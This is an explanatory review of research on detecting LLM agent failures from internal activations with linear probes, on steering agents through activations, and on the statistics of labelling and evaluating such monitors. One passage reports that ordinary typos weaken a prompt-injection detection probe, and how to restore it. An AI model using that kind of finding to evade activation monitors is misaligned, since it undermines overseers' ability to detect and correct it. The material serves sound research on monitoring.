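# Early failure detection and steering of LLM agents from internal representations: what the evidence shows so far

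## What it means to detect and correct an agent's failure from inside the model

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when a program lets it act in an environment such as a website or a code repository. The model writes a command, the environment executes it and returns a reply in text, and the model reads the reply and writes the next command. Each cycle is a step, and a complete attempt at a task is a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) cites failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. A failed run may use a lot of time and computation before anyone learns that it failed.

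Researchers have therefore asked whether the failure shows up sooner inside the model. As a language model produces text, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations, and a small classifier can learn to detect a property from them. If activations differ between runs heading for failure and runs heading for success, a monitor could warn before the agent takes the wrong action. A more ambitious idea is to alter the activations while the agent works, to steer a failing run toward success. Most studies that test either idea on agents are preprints or workshop papers from 2026.

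### One household task, step by step

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, describe a run that illustrates most of the problem. They had trained Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated home. The agent was told to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It began sensibly by moving toward the toilet and searching the shelves for the roll. Midway through, it stopped searching and issued commands as if there were a drawer with the paper inside. The room had no such drawer, so the commands were invalid and the run failed.

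In this run, the agent starts with an instruction u and a first observation. At each step t, the model draws an action a_t from a probability distribution π(a_t | history), where the history holds the instruction and every earlier action and observation. The environment executes the action, changes its state and returns a new observation, which is added to the history. The loop ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a step limit. Because the model receives the whole history at each step, once it mentions an invented drawer, that mention is part of its input at every later step.

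ALFWorld gives a reward only at the end, so the paper-roll run earns the same zero as a run that went wrong at its first command, even though its early steps were good. Partway through, the paper-roll run moved from a course likely to succeed to one likely to fail, which Kaur and colleagues call "reasoning drift."

Such failures are harder to identify than a typing error. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures, such as a command with a missing bracket, from trajectory-level failures, in which each command is well formed but the model has decided to do the wrong thing. They studied a failure similar to the invented drawer: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working on live websites, referred to page elements outside its list of possible actions in 32.6% of 2,071 actions. Most often it referred to a search box or similar control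 that fitted its strategy but was missing from the page. They also point out that a wrong decision can come several steps before the visible trouble, and that each of those steps executes properly. The drawer may therefore appear in the text later than the step at which the run went wrong, so anyone training a detector must first decide which steps to label as failing.

The agent's steps followed the ReAct format, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). *ReAct* adds free language to the agent's possible actions, so the agent can write out a thought before it issues a command. In another of Kaur and colleagues' examples, the agent has to clean a tomato. It writes that it needs to open the refrigerator to check for a tomato, then issues the command open[refrigerator]. The environment's response lists milk, a tomato, cheese and carrots in the refrigerator.

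A monitor can read an agent's written thoughts without access to the model's internals, but it is less clear how far those thoughts explain the agent's behaviour. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the performance of prompted ReAct agents in tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on expert demonstrations, so the finding does not transfer directly, but it is still a reason to be careful about treating a thought as a full explanation of the action that follows.

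### The test environments and the models

Five environments recur in this literature.

- ALFWorld sets household chores in text, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) counts 3,827 tasks in six categories, with baseline success rates that run from 20% for placing two objects to 95% for placing one.
- ScienceWorld sets elementary science experiments across several rooms. In one, the agent connects a battery, a light bulb and a metal fork to find out whether the fork conducts electricity. The final reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many sub-goals the agent reached.
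- WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent searches, clicks and buys an item that matches a request, for instance cheap wireless headphones with good reviews.
- TextCraft is a crafting game in text: the agent must make a target item by working through recipes of several steps.
- SWE-bench asks the agent to resolve real issues from software projects on GitHub. SWE-bench Verified is a checked subset of it.

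The models all have open weights and range from about 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to 70 billion (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). Few studies use models near the top of that range. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used the 70-billion-parameter model to study agents' traits, such as appetite for risk, and did not look at task failure. Most work on failure uses models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, though Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also probed two larger mixture-of-experts models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

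The studies leave out closed frontier models because outsiders cannot read their activations; commercial interfaces return only text and, at most, some token probabilities. Researchers also cannot use most public collections of recorded runs, because recomputing a run's activations requires access to the model that produced it. We therefore don't know whether the findings hold for the most capable agents.

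### Reading the activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. In Laguna-XS.2, the vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 40 layers; Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. Researchers can record the vector after any layer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) records it twice per layer, once after the attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and once after the component that processes each token on its own.

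A single step may contain hundreds of tokens, and most studies keep only the vector at the last token. This is sensible because a token's vector in these models can draw on all the text before it but none of the text after it. The studies differ in which token they count as last. Kaur and colleagues end the history with the environment's latest reply. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, use the final token of the agent's latest action, before the environment replies. They obtained these vectors afterward by feeding logged runs through the model again. A live monitor would need serving software that exports activations while the agent works.

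The classifier that reads the vector is a probe, usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the recorded vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The function σ then turns the sum into a probability p. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for vectors labeled "failure" and low for the rest. Some authors predict success instead, which only reverses the signs of w and b.

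The probe is deliberately simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a linear probe is simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task itself. If a linear probe separates failing from successful steps, the separation was already present in the activations. But a probe with a few thousand weights, trained on a few hundred runs, can still overfit to accidents of its training data. Ruan and colleagues, who have 800 runs for each combination of model and environment, therefore score each run with a probe trained only on other tasks.

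Most studies grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the fraction of all pairs of one failed run and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher failure score, with ties counted as half. For example, if two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The failed run at 0.9 outscores all three successful runs and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

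The AUROC of 0.83 measures how well the scores rank runs, but a monitor has to act on a threshold. If an operator in this example stops every run that scores above 0.5, one of the two failures and one of the three successes end early. The AUROC also depends on which runs go into the pairs, and this choice matters a great deal for agents.

### Changing the activations

Steering uses the same vectors in the other direction. During generation, a program replaces the activation h with

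h′ = h + αv

where v is a chosen direction and α sets how hard to push. The remaining layers then compute from h′ as though the model had produced it. The model's weights stay as they were and the agent receives no extra text, which separates steering from prompting, where the agent gets a written message.

The formula leaves open how to choose v and when to add it. Kaur and colleagues use a contrast between activations from successful and failing runs as v, whereas *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* uses the weights of a trained probe, scaled to length one. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a vector at the last token position at every generation step, with a separate strength for each steered layer. Kaur and colleagues intervene only once, at step 3 of the run.

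Steering along a probe's own direction raises the probe's score at the layer where the intervention is made, whatever the agent does next. Suppose the probe predicts success from the score w·h + b, where h is the activation. Steering adds αv to h, where v = w/‖w‖, so the new score is w·h′ + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖. A higher score after steering is therefore not evidence that the agent is doing better, which only the task outcome can show.

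### Three claims that need separate experiments

Three claims each need their own evidence: that activations carry information about failure, that this information is available early enough and concerns the particular run in progress, and that changing the activations prevents the failure. Discussions of this work often combine them. Kaur and colleagues' abstract, for example, presents a single framework for both early failure detection and intervention.

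Testing whether activations carry information about failure requires labelled runs, a probe, and tasks not used to train the probe. The test should also include a behavioural monitor, which is a detector that uses only information available from outside the model. Ruan and colleagues built one from token probabilities, the number of tokens, the length of the history, and a count of earlier replies containing words such as "error" or "invalid". If it had matched the probe, there would be little reason to read the activations. Even a perfect reading of the activations would not predict every outcome, because outcomes depend partly on things outside the model. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a web agent that performs the same computation before and after a site updates its content but gets different results.

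Whether a warning is early enough depends on what can still be saved. In Ruan and colleagues' data, more than a third of the runs ended within the first two rounds. For the paper-roll agent, a warning after the command about the drawer would add little to the environment's response. *Goal-Drift Probes*, which uses a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in ALFWorld, therefore tests whether drift is detectable in the residual stream before the agent emits the failing action. The test must also use only information available to a live monitor. A checkpoint at "20% of the run" depends on the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues place their checkpoints after a fixed number of turns.

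An early warning can reflect how hard the task is rather than how the current run is going. Success rates for different types of task in ALFWorld can be as far apart as 20% and 95%, so a detector that recognised only the task type would assign many failed runs a higher risk of failure than successful ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore also compute the AUROC within each task, comparing failed and successful runs of that task by the same model. Knowing that a task is hard helps an operator choose a model or decide whether to attempt the task, but deciding whether to stop an ongoing run requires evidence about that run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) likewise concludes that detectors should predict the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself.

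Testing whether changing activations prevents failure requires running the agent on the same tasks with and without steering, and preferably also with a random vector of the same size, because any disturbance may alter some outcomes. A probe's accuracy does not establish that steering with it will work. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding probe directions to the hidden states changed the outputs but did not consistently change success on held-out questions. Those evaluations were small and the models were of an unusual kind, so the results provide little direct evidence about agents. Kaur and colleagues report one steering test on agents, which they describe as preliminary. An operator can also act on a probe's warning without steering, by stopping the run, restarting it or sending the agent a message, but a gain from any of these would not test whether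 changing activations prevents failure.

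## Deciding which steps count as success or failure

A probe learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so what it detects depends on how the steps were labelled. ALFWorld gives only a single final reward, which does not grade individual steps. Kaur and colleagues therefore estimate how well the agent would do if it continued from each step, then use a statistical rule to label the step "success" or "failure" based on that estimate.

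### A reward for every step

The estimate follows a method that Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, devised for training agents. To score step t, the researcher freezes the run there and lets the agent finish the task N times. Because the agent samples its actions, the continuations differ. The step reward is the average of their final rewards:

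r_t = (1/N) · [R(τ_t, e_1) + … + R(τ_t, e_N)] for t < n

r_n = R(τ_n)

Here τ_t is the run up to step t, e_i is the i-th continuation, R is the environment's final reward and n is the last step. For step n, r is the reward the run itself earned. If two of ten continuations complete an ALFWorld task, r is 0.2. ScienceWorld gives partial credit, so an r of 0.5 can mean that half the continuations succeeded or that all of them reached half the sub-goals.

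The estimate is noisy when N is small. Xiong and colleagues used five continuations per step; Kaur and colleagues do not state their number. If an agent has an even chance of success from a given step, five continuations will produce at most one success, and therefore a reward of 0.2 or less, about 19% of the time. More continuations reduce the noise but require more computation. Even at five per step, a ten-step run requires 45 continuations.

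Xiong and colleagues checked their step rewards on WebShop, where a hand-written formula can score each page the agent visits. They compared how the rewards and the formula ranked pairs of actions from the same point in a run. The rankings agreed in up to 82% of pairs, but the researchers had kept only pairs whose estimated rewards differed by more than 0.35, which should be easier to rank.

Xiong and colleagues also compare the rewards of two actions on the same task with the same history, which largely cancels out the task's difficulty, whereas Kaur and colleagues judge the level of r itself. Suppose an agent completes 20% of one type of task and 95% of another. A sensible first step in the harder task would have a reward near 0.2, while a pointless first step in the easier one might have a reward of 0.9. A low r means that this agent will probably fail from here, whether or not the step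 was a mistake. *SCAN* (2025) likewise notes that, in step-by-step reasoning, labels of this kind measure what the model writing the continuations can still achieve, and that this model's limitations are a major source of label errors.

### Turning the reward into a label

Someone still has to decide how low a reward must be to count as failure. Kaur and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with reference cases of a known kind, called the calibration set. The comparison needs a score for how untypical a case is. For a successful step, they use 1 − r, since a low reward is untypical of success. For a failing step, they use r. Each new step then gets two p-values:

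p_s = (1 + number of successful calibration steps with reward ≤ r) / (n_s + 1)

p_f = (1 + number of failing calibration steps with reward ≥ r) / (n_f + 1)

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of successful and failing calibration steps. A small p_s means that almost no successful calibration step had a reward this low. A small p_f means that almost no failing one had a reward this high. With both thresholds set at 0.1, the rule is:

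- "success" if p_s ≥ 0.1 and p_f < 0.1
- "failure" if p_f ≥ 0.1 and p_s < 0.1

Suppose there are 19 successful and 19 failing calibration steps. All the successful steps have rewards of at least 0.3, and five of them have rewards of 0.5 or less. Twelve of the failing steps have rewards of at least 0.2, and four of those have rewards of at least 0.5. A new step with r = 0.2 gets p_s = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05 and p_f = (1 + 12)/20 = 0.65, so the rule labels it "failure". A step with r = 0.5 gets p_s = (1 + 5)/20 = 0.30 and p_f = (1 + 4)/20 = 0.25. The rule gives it no label because its reward is compatible with both success and failure.

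In this example, the procedure labels steps with rewards below 0.3 as failures and those above 0.7 as successes, and leaves the rest unlabeled. These cut-offs depend on the lowest successful reward and the highest failing one in the calibration set. Even one calibration step with a more extreme reward than the new step raises the p-value to 2/20, or 0.1, which is too high to exclude a label. A larger calibration set makes the cut-offs less sensitive to one unusual step. With fewer than ten calibration steps of a given label, the p-value for that label can never fall below 0.1, so the rule can never exclude it.

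Steps can also go unlabelled when the rewards of failing and successful steps are far apart. If every failing calibration step had a reward below 0.2 and every successful one above 0.8, a new step at 0.5 would get 0.05 for both kinds and match neither. Where to draw the line between success and failure is partly a convention. *SCAN* describes a common alternative that counts a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, which would make the step with r = 0.2 correct.

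Leaving out ambiguous steps is reasonable for finding a clean direction in the activations, but it is a problem for evaluating a monitor, which must score every step without access to r. For example, if the rule labels 60 of 100 steps and a probe classifies 57 of those correctly, the probe's accuracy is 95%. If it could only guess on the other 40, its accuracy over all 100 would be about 77%. Kaur and colleagues do not report how many steps their rule leaves out. Their ALFWorld accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which would be consistent with a test set of about 20 steps at each point in the run, though they could have chosen a small test set for reasons unrelated to the rule.

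### What the 10% guarantee covers

Kaur and colleagues prove that their rule has at most a 0.1 probability of labelling a successful step "failure", and at most a 0.1 probability of labelling a failing step "success". If a new successful step comes from the same distribution as the successful calibration steps, its reward is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so the chance that p_s falls below 0.1 is at most 0.1. The rule calls a step "failure" only if p_s is below 0.1 and a second condition also holds, which can only make the error less likely. The same argument with p_f covers the other error.

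The theorem limits the share of successful steps labelled "failure" to 10%, but it doesn't limit the share of "failure" labels that are wrong, which is what someone training a probe would most like to know. With 900 successful steps and 100 failing ones, the rule could label 90 successful steps and 60 failing ones "failure" and stay within the limit, yet 90 of those 150 labels would be wrong. The 10% is also a share of all successful steps, including unlabelled ones, so the error rate among the successful steps that do get a label can be higher.

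The proof requires the new step and the calibration steps of its kind to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. In ScienceWorld, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on 889 of 1,443 training trajectories and sensibly kept the rest for calibration and probe training, split equally. One of their two test sets consists of 165 tasks with new combinations of objects, new layouts or new scientific concepts, so calibration on the training tasks gives no guarantee for the labels in that set. Steps from the same run also share an instruction and a history, so they are not independent. Calibrating separately at each step number, with one step per run, would avoid this problem, but the paper does not specify whether the researchers did so.

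More fundamentally, the calibration steps need labels before the procedure can start. The meaning of the guarantee depends on how these steps are sorted into "successful" and "failing", but Kaur and colleagues do not explain how they did this, and their supplement contains only example tasks.

Each calibration step may have been labelled with the outcome of its run. The sensible early steps of the paper-roll run would then count as failures with high rewards. In the example above, one such step with a reward of 0.9 would raise the cut-off for "success" from 0.7 to 0.9. Alternatively, the steps may have been split at some value of r. The guarantee would then only cover agreement with a hand-picked threshold, and the conformal rule would add little beyond an unlabelled band around it. Labels based on human judgement would make the guarantee more meaningful, but the paper describes no annotation.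 As the paper stands, the 10% bounds apply only to how well the rule reproduces a set of earlier labels whose origin is unspecified.

The abstract also mentions directions for "success, failure or reasoning drift", but the rule labels steps only as success or failure. Drift might appear as a change from success to failure labels within a run, or as a sharp fall in r, but Kaur and colleagues do not define either as the onset of drift.

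### Three other ways to label a step

The choice of scheme can change most of the labels in a run. The table shows an invented ALFWorld run that is loosely based on the paper-roll case and uses the cut-offs from the example above.

| Step | Action | r | Conformal label | Outcome copied to every step | Annotated failing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes to the toilet | 0.8 | success | failure | 0 |
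| 2 | Searches a shelf | 0.8 | success | failure | 0 |
| 3 | Searches the same shelf again | 0.5 | none | failure | 0 |
| 4 | Tries to open a drawer that does not exist | 0.1 | failure | failure | 1 |
| 5 | Repeats the command | 0.0 | failure | failure | 0 |

**The run's final outcome.** Ruan and colleagues train a separate probe for each round on the runs still active at that round, and label each run by whether it eventually failed. This requires no extra sampling or human judgement. It also fits their purpose, because an operator deciding whether to stop a run wants to know how it will end. The outcome is in effect a step reward with N = 1, provided the agent sampled the original run the same way it would sample continuations. With enough runs, a probe trained on outcomes could learn the same thing as one trained on r, though from noisier labels.

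Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of individual steps. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run. Only one error per run was the critical one behind the failure, and the agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. Labeling every step by its run's outcome can therefore mark good steps and successful repairs as failures. Successful runs can also contain poor steps. The annotation guidelines for *CodeTracer* (2026) include a category for redundant steps, such as rereading a file, in runs that passed every test. Outcome labels also depend heavily on the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ranked runs by task difficulty alone, without looking at the run in question, and reached an AUROC of 0.945.

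**Test results after each code edit.** Researchers can check a coding agent's program at any point in its run. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, saved the program after every edit and recorded four yes-or-no properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether any test that passed at the start now fails. Each label applies until the next edit, and steps before the first edit get the original program's labels.

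These labels have the firmest basis of the four schemes because they record what the program does and don't depend on predicting the future. But they describe the program rather than the individual step. The median run in the study had 52 steps and two edits, so one test result can cover dozens of steps in which the agent only reads files or searches. Even when the agent is making good progress, its program fails the tests until the decisive edit, so an early "fail" label doesn't show that the run is going badly. Some properties also hardly vary. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 92% of the labels for parsing were positive, which leaves a probe few negative cases to learn from. The scheme also needs a test suite, which an agent shopping on a website does not have.

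**Annotated failing steps.** People can also read a failed run and mark where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and called the collection Who&When. They define a mistake as decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly from then on, would have turned failure into success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. An agent that acts correctly from step 2 onward will usually succeed, so even a mistake at step 2 that the agent soon repaired would count as decisive. The annotators therefore had to judge which mistake caused the failure.

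That judgement is slow and not always consistent. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations. Agreement seems to depend on the length and type of run. On Qi and colleagues' own benchmark, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for customer-service and tool-use runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators' agreement on the failing step was 0.64 before they discussed their differences, using a similar measure called Krippendorff's alpha.

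Language models can do the annotation more cheaply. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to pick the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, two of the three models agreed on another 346, and manual review settled the remaining 384. I would not take the agreement as proof of accuracy, since models can share the same errors. Qi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human-labeled step in only 29.4% of cases on average across seven datasets, and in 10% of the ALFWorld runs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, the newer Claude Opus 5 found the annotated step in only 51% of the shorter Who&When runs and 36% of the longer ones.

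*A Mechanistic Study* labels the annotated failing step 1 and every other step 0, with extra weight on the 1s because they are rare. In the table, step 5 therefore gets the same label as the sensible search at step 2, although the run is already lost. A probe trained on these labels learns to find the mistake, not to recognise that a run is failing. Who&When also contains no successful runs, so a probe trained on it cannot learn to distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed.

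*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to labeling the start of reasoning drift. For 95 failed runs, it records an "origin", the earliest step at which the state deviated in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step, because a run may go off course before the last good opportunity to correct it. In 42% of the runs, the origin was a decision by the agent. A warning system would ideally respond at the origin, but annotators find it by working back from a known failure.

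## Training a probe, and the results in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld

Once the steps are labeled, fitting a logistic regression to their activations takes little time. It is harder to make sure that a high score reflects information about failure rather than another difference between the two groups of steps, such as how late they come in a run. Most choices in training a probe are meant to rule out such alternative explanations.

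### Which token and which layer

Kaur and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the history, after the environment has responded, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues read them at the last token the agent wrote. When a command fails, activations read after the environment's response can reflect its error message, which a simple text search could also find. Reading at the agent's last token avoids counting detection of that message as a prediction of failure.

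A probe that reads a single token is also fragile. In *Latent Undertow*, about three ordinary typos per message lowered the detection rate of a probe for prompt injection (instructions planted in an agent's input to hijack it) by 12 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A typo's effect was strongest at the misspelled token and faded within about ten tokens, so adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the probe there recovered nearly all of the loss. Another remedy is to combine several tokens. The mean-pooled linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) computes w·x for every token's vector x and averages the results. In *Latent Undertow*, combining tokens cut the loss to at most 0.5 points when the typos were in one place and to about 3.8 points when they were spread through the message.

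Researchers usually find the layer by trial. Kaur and colleagues trained probes on all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B and reported layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues sampled every tenth layer of a 40-layer model. Trying several layers helps find the one where the information is easiest to read, but it also makes it more likely that some layer scores well by chance. A probe with a true accuracy of 75% will score 90% or more on 20 test steps about 9% of the time, so the best of 32 layers can look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when there are more tests.

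### One probe per step or one for all

Kaur and colleagues train a separate probe for every combination of layer and step. With 32 layers and steps 2 to 10, that makes 288 probes per environment. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* instead fits one probe per layer on the pooled steps of all training runs, then uses it to score every step of a new run.

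A pooled probe has more training data, but it can score well just by detecting how far the run has progressed. Suppose successful runs end by step 8 and failing ones continue to step 20. Every step after the eighth then comes from a failing run, so a probe that detects late steps will appear to detect failure. The activations do contain information about run length, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recovered almost perfectly (R² up to 0.98). The same problem affects probes that locate an annotated failing step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was correct in 67% to 96% of cases. Its accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replaying the run confirmed the decisive step.

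Separate probes avoid the problem because all the examples for one probe have the same step number. But each probe has fewer examples, and those for later probes come only from runs that are still going. A change in accuracy between steps 3 and 10 may therefore reflect a different set of runs. In part of their analysis, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues dealt with this by following a fixed group of runs that reached at least ten turns.

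Researchers who prefer a pooled probe can control for the step number in other ways. *Goal-Drift Probes* removes from the activations everything a linear model can use to predict the step number, then tests the probe on what is left. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains a second probe on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Shuffling keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which states are labeled successful, so the second probe can learn only from position. All 50 real probes had higher AUROC than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

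A single probe can also read the whole sequence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a small transformer that takes the activations from steps 1 to t and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Unlike a probe that scores each step in isolation, it can detect changes between steps. But it can learn more complex patterns than logistic regression, so good performance is weaker evidence that the activations already separated success from failure.

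### Keeping tasks apart

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data. Steps from one run share most of their text, and repeated attempts at a task share its instruction, so a probe trained on some of these steps and tested on others can succeed by recognising the run or the task. They also use only the training tasks to choose the strength of the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

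Different tasks can still have a lot in common. In the same study, probes could identify the software repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00, so a probe could learn which repositories tend to produce failures and use this to predict failure on new tasks from them. Holding out whole types of task is stricter, as *Goal-Drift Probes* did in ALFWorld. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also left entire types of scenario out of training. Neither splitting by task nor splitting by type prevents a probe from learning general signs that a task is hard.

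The claim that success and failure are "linearly separable" is informative only if it holds on held-out tasks, because a linear probe can separate almost any training set this small. Llama-2-7B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, and a linear probe in a space of that size can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in an unusual way. Kaur and colleagues had 554 ScienceWorld runs left after fine-tuning and trained probes on half of them (277). With one activation vector per run at each step, a probe could separate the training examples perfectly even if the labels were random.

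### Shuffled labels, random projections and run length

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe without changing the activations or test labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses this to check that performance depends on the match between activations and labels, not on the proportion of each label or the fitting procedure. With balanced labels, accuracy should fall to about 50%. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a probe can score by chance, which is particularly useful when the test set is small.

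*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a more demanding control, in which each word type gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

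Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replaced the activations with random noise, and the AUROC fell to near chance. When they instead gave the probe a feature that contained the outcome, it reached an AUROC of 1.000. This second check helps rule out a programming error as the cause of a weak result.

A random projection multiplies each activation vector by a fixed matrix of random numbers, for instance to reduce thousands of entries to 64. The projection keeps part of the original information, so a probe trained on the 64 numbers may score well above chance. Researchers sometimes treat this score as a floor, as *Goal-Drift Probes* does by listing it among its baselines. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* instead describes the projection as a test of compression, which seems right to me. If 64 random combinations work nearly as well as the full vector, the signal does not depend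 on a few specific entries, but this doesn't show whether the signal concerns failure.

A predictor that uses only run length is the control most likely to change the interpretation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built one from the token position, its logarithm and the number of agent turns. In pooled AUROC, it beat their best probe on Laguna-XS.2's 2,048-entry activations by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. In another dataset, however, Naagarajan and Streif found that an agent's internal states detected failed runs better than transcript length or text similarity did. A fuller comparison would include other features of the text, such as the eleven used in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, which include how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

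### The accuracies Kaur and colleagues report

Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama-2-7B agent for each environment. They split the ALFWorld training runs the same way as the ScienceWorld runs, using about 60% (1,710 of 2,851) for fine-tuning and dividing the rest equally between calibration and probe training. This kept the probes' training data separate from the runs the agent learned to imitate. It is unclear from the paper whether they trained the probes on the agent's own attempts at the remaining tasks or on expert demonstrations of them. If they used demonstrations, the probes learned from actions the agent had not chosen.

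Besides the 165 unfamiliar test tasks, which the paper calls "unseen", ScienceWorld has 360 "seen" ones that repeat or vary tasks from the agent's training. The results start at step 2 because the ScienceWorld agent always answers "OK" to its instructions at step 1. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four reported layers.

| Step | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld |
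|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 93–100% | 92% | 85–90% |
| 4 | 100% | 93–100% | 60–75% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 65–85% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 60–80% |
| 7 | 83–92% | 73–80% | 60–80% |
| 8 | 91–100% | 75% | 75–90% |
| 9 | 91% | 75% | 70–80% |
| 10 | 100% | 50–100% | 75% |

The probe's average accuracy is 97% on seen ScienceWorld tasks, 88% on unseen ones and 78% in ALFWorld. Its accuracy in ALFWorld is highest at step 2, when the agent has done very little, so the probe may be recognising hard tasks rather than early mistakes. From step 4 onward, its accuracy there averages about 75%.

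Kaur and colleagues suggest that the probes do better in ScienceWorld because its rewards are denser, with credit for sub-goals. This is plausible because partial credit distinguishes a continuation that nearly succeeded from one that achieved nothing, so averaging over a few continuations should give more precise step rewards and therefore cleaner labels. The paper does not test this explanation, but one could do so by reducing the ScienceWorld rewards to pass or fail, relabeling the steps and checking whether the probes' accuracy falls to ALFWorld's level.

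### How far the tables can be trusted

The paper does not give the number of labelled steps behind each accuracy. The multiples of 5% in the ALFWorld results point to about 20, though rounding could produce the same pattern. The paper also gives F1 scores to two decimal places, and these fit 20 steps as well, with ten of each label. F1 combines two kinds of error into one score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E)

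TP is the number of "positive" steps identified correctly, and E is the total number of errors. If there are ten steps of each label, and the probe identifies seven positive steps correctly and makes three errors in total, its accuracy is 17/20, or 85%, and its F1 is 14/17, or 0.82. The paper reports these same values for layer 8 at step 3.

Each accuracy is very uncertain if it is based on only 20 labelled steps. The exact 95% confidence interval is 51% to 91% for 15 correct out of 20, and 75% to almost 100% for 19 out of 20, the result at step 2. These intervals are too wide to establish which layer is best or whether accuracy really changes between, say, steps 7 and 8. The results as a whole are still hard to explain by chance. Across the nine steps, the layer-32 probes would have been right on 148 of 180 labelled steps, whereas guessing would be right on about 90.

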